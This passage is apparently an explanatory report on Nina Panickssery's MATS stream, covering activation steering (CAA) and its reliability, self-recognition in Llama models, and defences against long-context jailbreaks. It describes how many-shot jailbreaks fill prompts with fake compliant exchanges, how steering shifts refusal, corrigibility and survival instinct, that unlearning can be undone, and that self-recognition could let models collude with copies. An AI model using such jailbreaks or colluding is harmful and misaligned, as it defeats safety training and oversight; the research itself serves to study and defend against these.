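# Nina Panickssery's MATS research stream: activation steering and model personas

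## What is the stream, and what did it set out to study?

Nina Panickssery, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has mentored early-career researchers through MATS, an AI safety fellowship. MATS calls a mentor and their fellows a stream. Panickssery's stream works on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a trained AI model, with a practical emphasis on using a model's internal activity to monitor or change its behavior. Panickssery's own fellowship project in 2023 showed that adding a computed vector to a language model's internal activity can make the model more or less likely to flatter its user. Other groups have since applied similar tools to a chatbot's whole character.

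MATS stands for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The program started in late 2021, and by November 2024 MATS counted 344 fellows and 69 mentors. Each cohort spends about ten weeks in Berkeley doing research and attending talks and workshops. The winter 2026 cohort had 87 fellows and more than 50 mentors, according to MATS (2026).

Applicants can apply to as many mentors as they like, and those accepted by several can generally choose among them. *MATS mentor selection*, a post about the winter 2024–25 round, describes a "chain of trust" in which advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose the project. A mentor's published profile therefore serves more to attract applicants than to set out a research plan.

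### From fellow to mentor

Panickssery, who earlier published as Nina Rimsky, studied biomedical engineering at Imperial College London and worked as a software engineer at the payments company Stripe. Panickssery moved into AI safety through the summer 2023 MATS cohort, with Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, as mentor. The cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, and consisted of four weeks of remote training and eight weeks of research in Berkeley, with a four-month extension. According to MATS's *Nina Panickssery*, the result was *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. Panickssery then joined Anthropic and began to mentor.

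### Inside a language model

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, if a user types, "I'm sure the capital of Australia is Sydney. Am I right?", a sycophantic model might reply, "Yes, well remembered!", even though the capital is Canberra.

The model computes its reply using only arithmetic. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. If a layer receives *x* and computes *f(x)*, it passes *x + f(x)* to the next layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, including "Yes" and "No". Activations are all the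 numbers the network computes along the way, including the residual stream. They change with the text, while the model's weights, which are set during training, stay the same.

Because layers work by addition, an experimenter can add something too. If *v* is a vector pointing from the activations typical of honest answers toward those typical of flattering ones, replacing *x* with *x + v* at some layer should make "Yes" more likely in the Sydney exchange, and replacing it with *x − v* should make it less likely. This is called steering, and *v* is a steering vector. Measuring how far *x* extends along *v* also gives an estimate of whether the model is about to flatter. Both uses belong to concept-based interpretability, the study of how activations represent concepts that people can name.

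A newly trained model predicts text, so it might continue the Sydney question with three more quiz questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the usual method, in which developers fine-tune the model on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The training format labels each stretch of text by role. System text carries authority, user text may contain errors or harmful requests, and assistant text is what the training tries to improve.

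The model's persona is the character this process produces, meaning its traits, its manner and the values it appears to hold. Those traits can include a tendency to flatter or a readiness to refuse harmful requests.

### The research directions

In a profile on *AI Interpretability*, MATS's page for prospective fellows, Panickssery offers to supervise "a variety of projects in LLM interpretability and adversarial robustness", with a preference for practical uses of concept-based methods. The profile lists five directions, each in one line. Most of the detail below comes from related research.

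The first topic on the list is steering and overseeing models after deployment. A company can read its public chatbot's replies and retrain the model, but a reply may look innocent, and retraining takes time. The company could also intervene on the model's activations. In the Sydney case, a monitor could measure flattery while the model processes the question, and the operator could subtract the flattery vector for that reply only. The practical question is whether such methods work on ordinary traffic without making the model's other answers worse.

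The next direction, on long conversations, covers persona drift, which is a model's gradual departure from its usual persona, and long-context jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training is meant to prevent. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real request. Cem Anil and colleagues, including Panickssery, identified the attack in 2024. They found that the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer, which shrinks as the answer becomes more probable, falls as a power law in the number of examples, so adding examples keeps helping the attacker for as long as they fit in the prompt.

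The attack is hard to fix because it exploits a useful ability. A model that sees pairs of English and French words in its prompt will translate the next word, and few developers would want to lose that. A mitigation has to stop the model from picking up bad behavior from its context while leaving it able to pick up a translation task. In *Role embeddings*, a 2025 post, Panickssery and Christopher Ackerman argue that the model will keep showing a trait if the conversation contains strong enough evidence that the assistant has it. This plausibly explains drift as well as jailbreaks, but their experiments dealt only with jailbreaks.

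Panickssery also wanted to understand how post-training techniques affect a model's representations and mechanisms. Training might create a new internal direction, such as one for refusal, or it might only connect an existing direction to the model's output. This matters for steering because a vector computed on one version of a model may represent something different in another. One way to find out what training changed is to compare a base model with the chat model built from it, as *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) did for a model's ability to recognize its own writing.

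Machine unlearning means trying to remove knowledge or a skill, such as knowledge useful for building a weapon, from a model. Panickssery proposed work both on unlearning and on red-teaming it, or attacking the treated model to see whether the knowledge comes back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the papers that MATS lists with its winter 2025 cohort, Bruce Lee and colleagues report that a few steps of further training can undo the effects of current unlearning methods. This suggests that the knowledge was still in the model and that unlearning had only suppressed its use.

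The last research direction is improving the tools themselves. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from activations whether a concept is present, and feature extraction is the search for directions that represent concepts. Either can pick up something other than the intended concept. If every flattering answer in the training examples begins with "Yes", a probe for flattery may only detect "Yes". In the self-recognition study, Ackerman and Panickssery tried to guard against this by removing from their vector whatever it shared with simple contrasts such as "Yes" against "No". Newer tools had not solved this problem. In another paper on the MATS cohort page, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Adding them to simple probing methods did not consistently improve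 results.

Personas appear by name in only one of the five lines, and steering in one other. Panickssery asked mainly for experience with Python, the PyTorch library and some interpretability work on language models. She was also "flexible about choice of project", so a fellow could have joined the stream without ever computing a steering vector.

### Cohorts, fellows and papers

The fellows' work is harder to establish, because MATS writes that Panickssery "has mentored a number of SPAR and MATS cohorts" but gives no dates or names. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a separate mentorship program.

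The dated evidence links Panickssery's mentoring to only one MATS cohort, winter 2024–25, which ran from January 6 to March 14, 2025. In November 2024, MATS announced five interpretability mentors for that cohort: Neel Nanda, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Arthur Conmy, Lee Sharkey and Panickssery. The undated page with Panickssery's profile lists the same five and one more, so it probably dates from that recruitment round or one close to it. *MATS mentor selection* counts 77 fellows in the cohort but doesn't record which of them, if any, worked with Panickssery. On its page for the cohort, MATS has "Coming soon" in place of a list of streams, and it does the same for summer 2024.

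The summer 2025 record is much better because MATS (2025) lists every project with its mentor. Panickssery is not among the mentors. The list includes a project on personas, Christina Lu's "Persona Subspace", but Lu's mentor was Joe Benton, also of Anthropic. *Open Character Training*, a persona paper that MATS lists with the winter 2025 cohort, has Hubinger as its senior author. Arjun Panickssery, who also appears on these pages, is a different researcher.

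Co-authorship with Panickssery doesn't establish that a paper came from the MATS stream, because she has worked with junior researchers through several programs. Her web page, *Research*, mentions MATS, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows Program but doesn't assign the papers it lists to any of them. Better evidence comes from the informal posts in which the researchers first described their results. Ackerman credited SPAR in *Investigating the ability of LLMs to recognize their own writing*, the July 2024 report that preceded the self-recognition paper. Panickssery and Ackerman also credited SPAR in *Role embeddings*, as did Sarah Ball in *Jailbreak steering generalization*, a post on the research that became *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026).

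The research on refusal is the easiest to misattribute, because Panickssery co-authored the resulting MATS paper but the work came from Neel Nanda's stream. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso started it in SPAR with Panickssery as their mentor, as they state in *Refusal mechanisms*, a December 2023 post. They continued it in Nanda's MATS stream in the winter of 2023–24, which led to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024).

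| Work | Year | Collaborators | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* | 2023 (ACL 2024) | Gabrieli, Schulz, Tong, Hubinger, Turner | MATS, with Panickssery as a fellow |
| *Refusal mechanisms* | 2023 | Arditi, Obeso | SPAR, with Panickssery as mentor |
| Refusal paper, Arditi and colleagues | 2024 | Arditi, Obeso, Syed, Paleka, Gurnee, Nanda | MATS, Nanda's stream |
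| Jailbreak study, Ball and colleagues | 2024 (EACL 2026) | Ball, Kreuter | SPAR |
| Self-recognition paper, Ackerman and Panickssery | 2024 (ICLR 2025) | Ackerman | SPAR |
| *Role embeddings* | 2025 | Ackerman | SPAR |
| *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery | 2025 | Ackerman | Not known; follows on from *Role embeddings* |

No paper or post in this report has a documented link to Panickssery's MATS stream. The SPAR projects are the best available evidence of what Panickssery's mentoring produced, and they fit the MATS profile fairly well. *Role embeddings* attempts to defend against long-context jailbreaks, and the self-recognition paper is relevant to the effects of post-training. None of the projects is about unlearning.

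### Panickssery's present role

Panickssery now works on pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a model learns to predict text. *Research* lists a 2025 post with Anthropic colleagues on making models safer by filtering the data they learn from. Filtering keeps a model from learning things that unlearning would otherwise have to remove.

Anthropic's part in MATS has also changed. Its mentors now share a single application and pitch projects to the incoming fellows, who have about a week to try some before stating their preferences. MATS's *Anthropic* page, as archived in November 2026, lists eleven mentors for this joint stream. They include Jack Lindsey, who leads a team that studies personas among other things, but not Panickssery. The list covers only the Anthropic stream, however, and as late as August 2026 Panickssery's own page still mentioned collaborating with safety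 researchers through MATS.

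## How does contrastive activation addition work, and how reliable is it?

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method from Panickssery's MATS fellowship, computes its steering vector by averaging over many pairs of examples. In the original tests, it shifted most behaviors in the intended direction on average. In later tests, it pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of individual inputs.

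### From one pair of prompts to many

CAA extends activation addition, a simpler method that needs only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They multiplied the difference by a chosen number and added it at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the model continued with an insult when unsteered and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when steered. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

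The method's weakness is that "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. They are also used differently, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) noted in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviors or prompts, so they averaged over hundreds of pairs. Differences that vary randomly between pairs should then mostly cancel, leaving what the pairs have in common.

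### The method step by step

CAA starts from questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the target behavior. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, one question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer A is to consent, and answer B is to refuse. The experimenter makes two copies of the question and ends one with "A" and the other with "B", so the copies differ only in the last letter.

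The experimenter runs the model on both copies and records the residual stream at that letter, in one chosen layer. A single letter can carry a behavior because the model has to continue from it. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 continue from a letter they had chosen, it typically wrote a justification for that answer.

The steering vector is the average difference:

*v* = (1/|*D*|) Σ [*a*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *a*(*x*, *y*⁻)]

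Here *D* is the set of questions and |*D*| is the number of questions in it. *x* is the text of one question, *y*⁺ is the letter of the answer that shows the behavior, and *y*⁻ is the letter of the other answer. *a*(*x*, *y*⁺) is the activation vector at the letter when the question ends in *y*⁺, and Σ is the sum over all the questions.

To steer the model, the experimenter adds *cv* to the residual stream *h* at that layer, at every token after the user's prompt. The steering coefficient *c* is positive to increase the behavior and negative to reduce it.

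Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers (4,096 in the smaller Llama 2 model), but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first number tracks sycophancy and the second tracks something irrelevant, such as the topic.

| Pair | Sycophantic answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 4) | (3, −2) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

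The differences add up to (6, 0), so *v* = (2, 0). If the activation at this layer is *h* = (1, 3) on a new question, a coefficient of 1 changes it to (3, 3) and a coefficient of −1 changes it to (−1, 3). The second number stays at 3 either way. A vector from pair 2 alone would have been (3, −2), and adding it would have changed the topic as well as the sycophancy.

### Results on Llama 2 Chat

Panickssery and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023. Both are far weaker than current models. The seven behaviors were coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination (making up facts), myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. They built each vector from 290 to 1,000 questions and held back 50 more for testing.

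To choose a layer, the researchers tested steering at every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1. The effect peaked around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. The vector from layer 13 also worked when applied at nearby layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. By then the model may already have used the information that the vector changes.

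The table gives the smaller model's average scores at three coefficients. The multiple-choice score is the probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behavior. For the open-ended score, GPT-4 rated the model's free-form answers from 0 to 10.

| Behavior | Multiple choice, −1 | 0 | +1 | Open-ended, −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
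| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

(The open-ended score for survival instinct runs opposite to its name, because the instructions told GPT-4 to give high marks for accepting shutdown.)

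CAA shifted most scores in the intended direction, some of them by a lot. Subtracting the vector lowered the multiple-choice scores for all seven behaviors, but adding it raised only five, so the paper's statement that CAA "can consistently steer" the multiple-choice results for all seven is too strong. In open-ended answers, adding or subtracting the vector barely changed refusal.

Sycophancy is an odd case because the vector had opposite effects on multiple-choice and open-ended answers. The 1,000 sycophancy questions typically had users describe themselves and then ask which of two statements the assistant agreed with. Adding the vector made the model less likely to pick the sycophantic option, with the score falling from 0.69 to 0.62 in the smaller model and from 0.63 to 0.60 in the larger one. In open-ended answers, the same vector more than doubled the average score, from 0.58 to 1.26,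 though that is still low on a scale that runs to 10. Stronger steering had more visible effects. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea with a coefficient of 2 and warned about sugar and fat with a coefficient of −2.

The sycophancy vector also had a small effect on truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, subtracting the vector raised the larger model's average score from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the score to 0.57.

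Vectors computed on the base model also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. Post-training therefore seems to have kept much of the base model's representation of these behaviors, which is relevant to Panickssery's later interest in what post-training changes.

### Comparison with prompts and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a more corrigible model could simply ask for one in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. In the larger model, a one-sentence instruction raised the corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. The combination gave the highest score for five of the seven behaviors, but for sycophancy and refusal the prompt did better without the vector. The prompts were short, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that better ones might have achieved more. The experiment therefore shows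 that steering can add to the effect of a simple prompt, but it doesn't show that steering works better than a good prompt.

They also fine-tuned the smaller model on the same questions. In open-ended answers, fine-tuning toward the behavior produced a higher score than steering alone for five of the seven behaviors. For corrigibility, fine-tuning scored 6.49, steering 4.70 and the two together 7.28. Sycophancy was again an exception. The fine-tuned model scored 0.00 on open-ended questions, so training on answer letters had not made it flatter people in prose, whereas steering had some effect. Both methods were quick at this scale. Fine-tuning took about 10 minutes on two graphics processors, and computing a vector took less than five minutes on one.

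"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested whether steering reduces general ability, using questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with each question cut down to two options. Without steering, the larger model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Adding each of the seven vectors in turn gave averages between 0.59 and 0.65, and subtracting them gave averages between 0.57 and 0.64.

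Panickssery and colleagues concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance, but the drops look more serious given that guessing would score 0.5. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score to 0.57, removing nearly half of the model's margin over chance, and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.58. These are the two vectors a developer would want to subtract. Larger coefficients also made the text worse, which limits how strongly anyone can steer the model.

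### Failures on individual inputs

These results are all averages, which can rise even if steering backfires on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore examined steering's effect on each input separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested CAA on two models, the smaller Llama 2 Chat and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 datasets. Most of the datasets had 1,000 questions about a model's personality, beliefs or goals.

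Their measure of steerability uses logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. For each question, they took the logit of the answer showing the behavior minus the logit of the other answer. They computed this difference at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Steerability is the slope of that line, and a negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

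Every dataset had a wide spread of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Some behaviors hardly responded to steering.

The answer format explains part of the variation between inputs. Tan and colleagues had randomized which letter stood for the behavior, so the difference between "A" and "B" should have canceled out in the average. Even so, many vectors worked better when the target answer was one letter rather than the other, and the same was true of "Yes" and "No". The favored letter varied by dataset. This bias accounted for much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

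Switching models didn't help much. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 were mostly easy in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean the same order in both). This suggests that whether steering works depends more on the behavior and the questions than on the model.

The vectors generalized better when the prompt changed. Tan and colleagues computed each vector with an ordinary prompt and tested it with instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Steerability in the original and changed settings had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen, though steering was usually somewhat weaker in the changed setting. Vectors also generalized better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This last relationship was weak, but it points to a practical problem, since people mostly want to steer a model toward things it doesn't already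 do.

### What predicts failure

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), found that noise from using too few pairs doesn't fully explain why CAA is unreliable. It expands on a shorter paper by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The thesis tested CAA on 36 datasets of the same kind with the smaller Llama 2 Chat model, using 250 questions to compute each vector and 500 to test it. For most datasets, the vector had almost stopped changing direction by about 150 questions. But steering moved about a third of the test inputs the wrong way, with a range from 3% to 50% across datasets.

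Braun found two properties of the activations that predict which datasets fail. One is directional agreement, or how closely each pair's difference aligns with the average difference, measured by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the worked example above, the three differences have an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with *v*. If they had instead been (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (1, −2), the average would be (1, 0), which still looks like a clean sycophancy vector, but the average similarity would be only 0.33. The second difference points partly backward, so adding *v* would push the model away from the behavior on inputs like that one, and using more pairs of the same mixture would not help.

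Disagreement also shortens the vector, because opposing differences cancel. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones.

The other property is how well the activations for answers with the behavior separate from those for answers without it. Braun projected both sets onto the line through their averages. In steerable datasets they formed two tight clusters along this line, while in the others they overlapped. The measure of separation, *d*′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread around them. Datasets with higher *d*′ tended to have larger steering effects and fewer reversals, as did those with higher directional agreement.

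These correlations help to identify behaviors that will steer badly, but raising agreement artificially doesn't seem to make them steer well. One of Braun's experiments compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with an explicit instruction to show or avoid the behavior and some with five example answers. The added instructions and examples made the differences agree much more closely, but no prompt type was clearly better at steering, and each still moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way. The test questions all used the original answer-letter format, which may have favored vectors that came from it. Braun interprets the results to mean that a model represents some behaviors in a way that no single direction captures, so adding the same vector to every input can't work.

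The same kind of predictor works for newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested CAA on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, or 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for a little under 60% of the variation, so the ratio is a useful check before deployment but not a substitute for testing the vector.

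All three reliability studies used multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues justified this by citing earlier findings that multiple-choice and open-ended results generally correlate. Sycophancy in Llama 2 was an important exception for this line of research. The rate of reversals in ordinary conversation could therefore be higher or lower than a third.

### What else a vector carries

A steering vector that changes the target behavior may also change other things. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split each vector into up to 16 component directions by training a small sparse autoencoder on differences between individual activations. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with each component separately and had another AI model describe the effect.

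One vector came from contrasting answers to medical research questions with answers to general ones. In one layer of Qwen, it broke down into separate directions for cell signaling, medical treatment, disease and talk of research studies. Steering with the whole vector produced a mixture of these topics that changed from prompt to prompt, while the components had more consistent effects. Some of that consistency arose because the researchers had filtered out unclear components.

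Another vector, built by contrasting unsafe answers with safe ones, included components for refusing requests, which worked against its main effect. A steering vector can be weak because some of its components counteract others.

Hiramatsu and colleagues averaged over every token of loosely matched answers, while CAA compares two copies of a question that differ in one letter. CAA's tighter pairing should keep out differences in topic. It protects less against concepts that regularly accompany the behavior, such as a warm tone in flattering answers, because these are present in every pair and averaging doesn't remove them.

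## What did Panickssery's mentees find?

Junior researchers working with Panickssery, mostly through SPAR, studied how well a chat model tells its own words from other people's, and how to protect it from attackers who exploit its confusion between the two. They found that one small model recognizes its own writing a little better than chance, and that adding a single vector can make it claim or disown any text in a test. Ordinary fine-tuning stopped nearly all many-shot jailbreaks in the same family of models, and vector methods did not reliably improve on that.

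### Testing self-recognition

Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether Llama3-8b-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2024, has learned its own writing style or only picks up superficial cues. This matters for safety because a model that recognizes itself could, for example, collude with copies of itself.

They gave the model the same writing tasks that people had done. For three datasets, the model mostly summarized news or Wikipedia articles. For the fourth, it continued passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act. They used about 1,000 texts from each dataset.

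In the paired test, the model was given its own text beside another author's and had to pick the one it had written. It was given each pair twice, in opposite orders, so a bias toward answering "1" couldn't raise its score. In the individual test, it was given one text and answered "Yes" or "No". Ackerman and Panickssery counted a success when "Yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the other author's. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

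At first the model was surprisingly good at picking out its own text from a pair, and in three datasets it could also distinguish its texts from those of other AI models. Length partly explained this. Its news summaries were typically one and a half times as long as the human ones, and it tended to pick the longer text as its own. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it could still distinguish its writing from a person's, though usually less well. An interim report, which places the project in SPAR, gives a success rate of about 66% to 73% after such controls. But the model lost most or all of its ability to distinguish its writing from that of other chat models.

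The individual test was harder, as these success rates against human text show:

| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia tasks | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model beat chance in every dataset except Wikipedia, and the base model never did.

Another possible shortcut was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, but the chat model apparently didn't use it. Across all the comparisons, the correlation between perplexity and the model's choices was never above 0.16. Choosing the text with lower perplexity would have given almost perfect results in the continuation dataset, where the model's own text had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs.

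Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model succeeds because post-training exposed it to its own answers, exposure the base model lacks. Their best example is again length. On news summaries, both models wrote more than people did and used length as a cue, but the base model attributed the longer texts to someone else, while the chat model correctly attributed them to itself.

This explanation is plausible, but there are others. Base models are generally bad at following instructions, and in the interim report the base model claimed to have written nearly every text it saw. The texts may also have contained clues that Llama could use without self-knowledge, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic, could tell Llama's writing from human writing at better than chance in all four datasets. And because Llama could barely tell its trimmed texts from those of other chat models,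 it may recognize the style of chatbots in general. Llama's explanations of its answers didn't help, because it denied writing one human-written summary on the grounds that it was straightforward and brief, then claimed to have written another for much the same reasons.

### A vector for authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery looked for the source of these judgments using the same kind of averaging as CAA. They took 290 pairs in which the model had correctly labeled its own text as its own and the human text as not its own, and averaged the difference in activations. The most useful vector came from the last token before the answer. When they translated it into words, one direction gave "my" and "I", and the other gave "their" and "other".

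Steering worked best at layers 14 to 16 of the model's 32. With multipliers of about 3 to 6, adding the vector made the model claim to have written every text in the test, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them, whoever the author was. Without steering, the model had claimed about 35% of the human-written texts. Stronger steering did not always have a larger effect, and a multiplier of 10 at layer 16 raised that share to only about 80%.

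The effect carried over to open-ended answers. When shown a news report about election lawsuits, the unsteered model guessed that a journalist had written it, while the steered model answered, "I think that I wrote this!" In another test, the steered model identified itself as Optimus Prime, which the question described as a humanoid robot developed by Tesla.

The vector could have been making the model more agreeable rather than more possessive, so the researchers also tried it on an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names. Adding it at layer 16 had no effect, but strongly subtracting it had a modest effect. On questions about Roman numerals, however, the vector sometimes pushed the model toward the answer labeled "A", even though the researchers had tried to remove that kind of bias.

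Adding a large vector can also force a behavior through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed the direction at layer 16, the probability that the model would claim to have written a text fell from about 50% to under 30%. The removal didn't affect the unrelated tasks or the base model.

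They then added the vector only to the text being judged, a technique they call coloring. This also changed the model's judgments in both directions. It worked even in the paired test, where the model answers "1" or "2", so the vector couldn't simply push it toward "Yes". The vector can therefore change how the model processes a text as well as how it answers afterward.

But the model doesn't seem to depend much on this direction when it reads. Removing the direction from the text made the correct answer less probable in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. Ackerman and Panickssery interpret the vector as something close to a concept of "self", built from the kind of text that post-training rewards. It could also partly represent friendly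 assistant prose.

### Newer work on self-recognition

A follow-up by another researcher suggests that the model recognizes its usual character. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written certain one-sentence news summaries. The model put the probability at 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. G. then had the model write summaries in different personas, including a librarian and a pirate. Back in its usual persona, it put the probability at 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's, although it had written both.

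Across 22 personas, the further a persona's activations were from those of the model's usual persona, the Assistant, the less likely the model was to say it had written that persona's summaries (a correlation of −0.88). When the model judged in a persona, it usually claimed that persona's own summaries, but some of its judgments of other personas' summaries were asymmetric. As a pirate, it gave a probability of 0.97 that it had written the dragon's summaries, but as a dragon it gave only 0.30 for the pirate's.

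G. proposes that a model in a distinctive persona compares how predictable the text is for that persona with how predictable it would be for the Assistant. This comparison predicted the verdicts of the pirate, the dragon and similar personas better than a comparison with the text's actual author did. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model. It is compatible with the earlier result on perplexity, because predictability alone doesn't determine this model's verdicts either. Memorized text such as the Declaration of Independence is highly predictable for the model, but the model still labels it as not its own.

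*LLM Self-Recognition* (ICML 2026) reports a much higher score on a different task. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) ran each text through the model, averaged its activations at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to separate the model's summaries of BBC articles from human ones. They never asked the model who wrote a text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier scored 99.2% without seeing the original article or instructions. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random text by the model above a random human one, so guessing would again give 50%.

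The gap between this result and the 61% that Ackerman and Panickssery found on BBC summaries shows how much the results depend on the question. A classifier trained on thousands of labeled examples can find information that the model doesn't use when it answers. This test also compared the model's writing only with human writing, so the classifier may have learned to detect AI writing in general.

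Ardoin and colleagues then used steering to give a model a signature. They added a different random vector to the activations of each of two identical copies as it wrote, with 99.7% of each vector's entries set to zero to protect the quality of the text. They then ran the finished texts through the unsteered model, and a second classifier used the resulting activations to identify which copy had written each one. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B but only about 84% to 85% for a model with 1 billion parameters. The signature mostly survived automatic paraphrasing. Detecting it requires access to the model's activations, so an outsider couldn't check a text from a closed model this way.

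### Marking who wrote each token

Ackerman and Panickssery also hypothesized that adding the self-recognition vector to the model's own words and subtracting it from the user's could stop users from passing off invented replies as the model's.

Two other projects that began under Panickssery's mentorship studied how jailbreaks and refusals work inside a model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found signs that different kinds of jailbreak change a model's activations in similar ways. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request.

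*Role embeddings* addresses models' confusion about who wrote which text. A model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, with tags only where each message begins and ends. It also infers the author from what the text looks like. If part of a user's message resembles the assistant's earlier replies, the model may treat it as evidence of how the assistant behaves. Letting only the developer insert the official tags doesn't fully solve this, because the model also responds to the resemblance. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this by showing the model many examples of an assistant misbehaving.

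Panickssery and Ackerman's remedy, which they credit to Cem Anil, is to mark every token with its author. In the simpler version, they add one fixed vector to each user token and another to each assistant token as the text enters the model. In the stronger version, they do it at every layer except the last and also remove any trace of the other role:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r* + *γ*|*h*|*r* − (*h*·*s*)*s*

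Here *h* is the residual stream at a token and |*h*| is its length. *r* is a vector of length 1 for the role that wrote the token, *s* is the vector for the other role, and *h*·*r* measures how far *h* extends along *r*. *γ* sets the strength of the mark and was 0.5 in the main test. Suppose *h* has three numbers, the first standing for "user" and the second for "assistant". If a user token has *h* = (2, 3, 6), then |*h*| is 7 and *h* becomes (3.5, 0, 6). The third number, which carries the rest of the meaning, stays the same.

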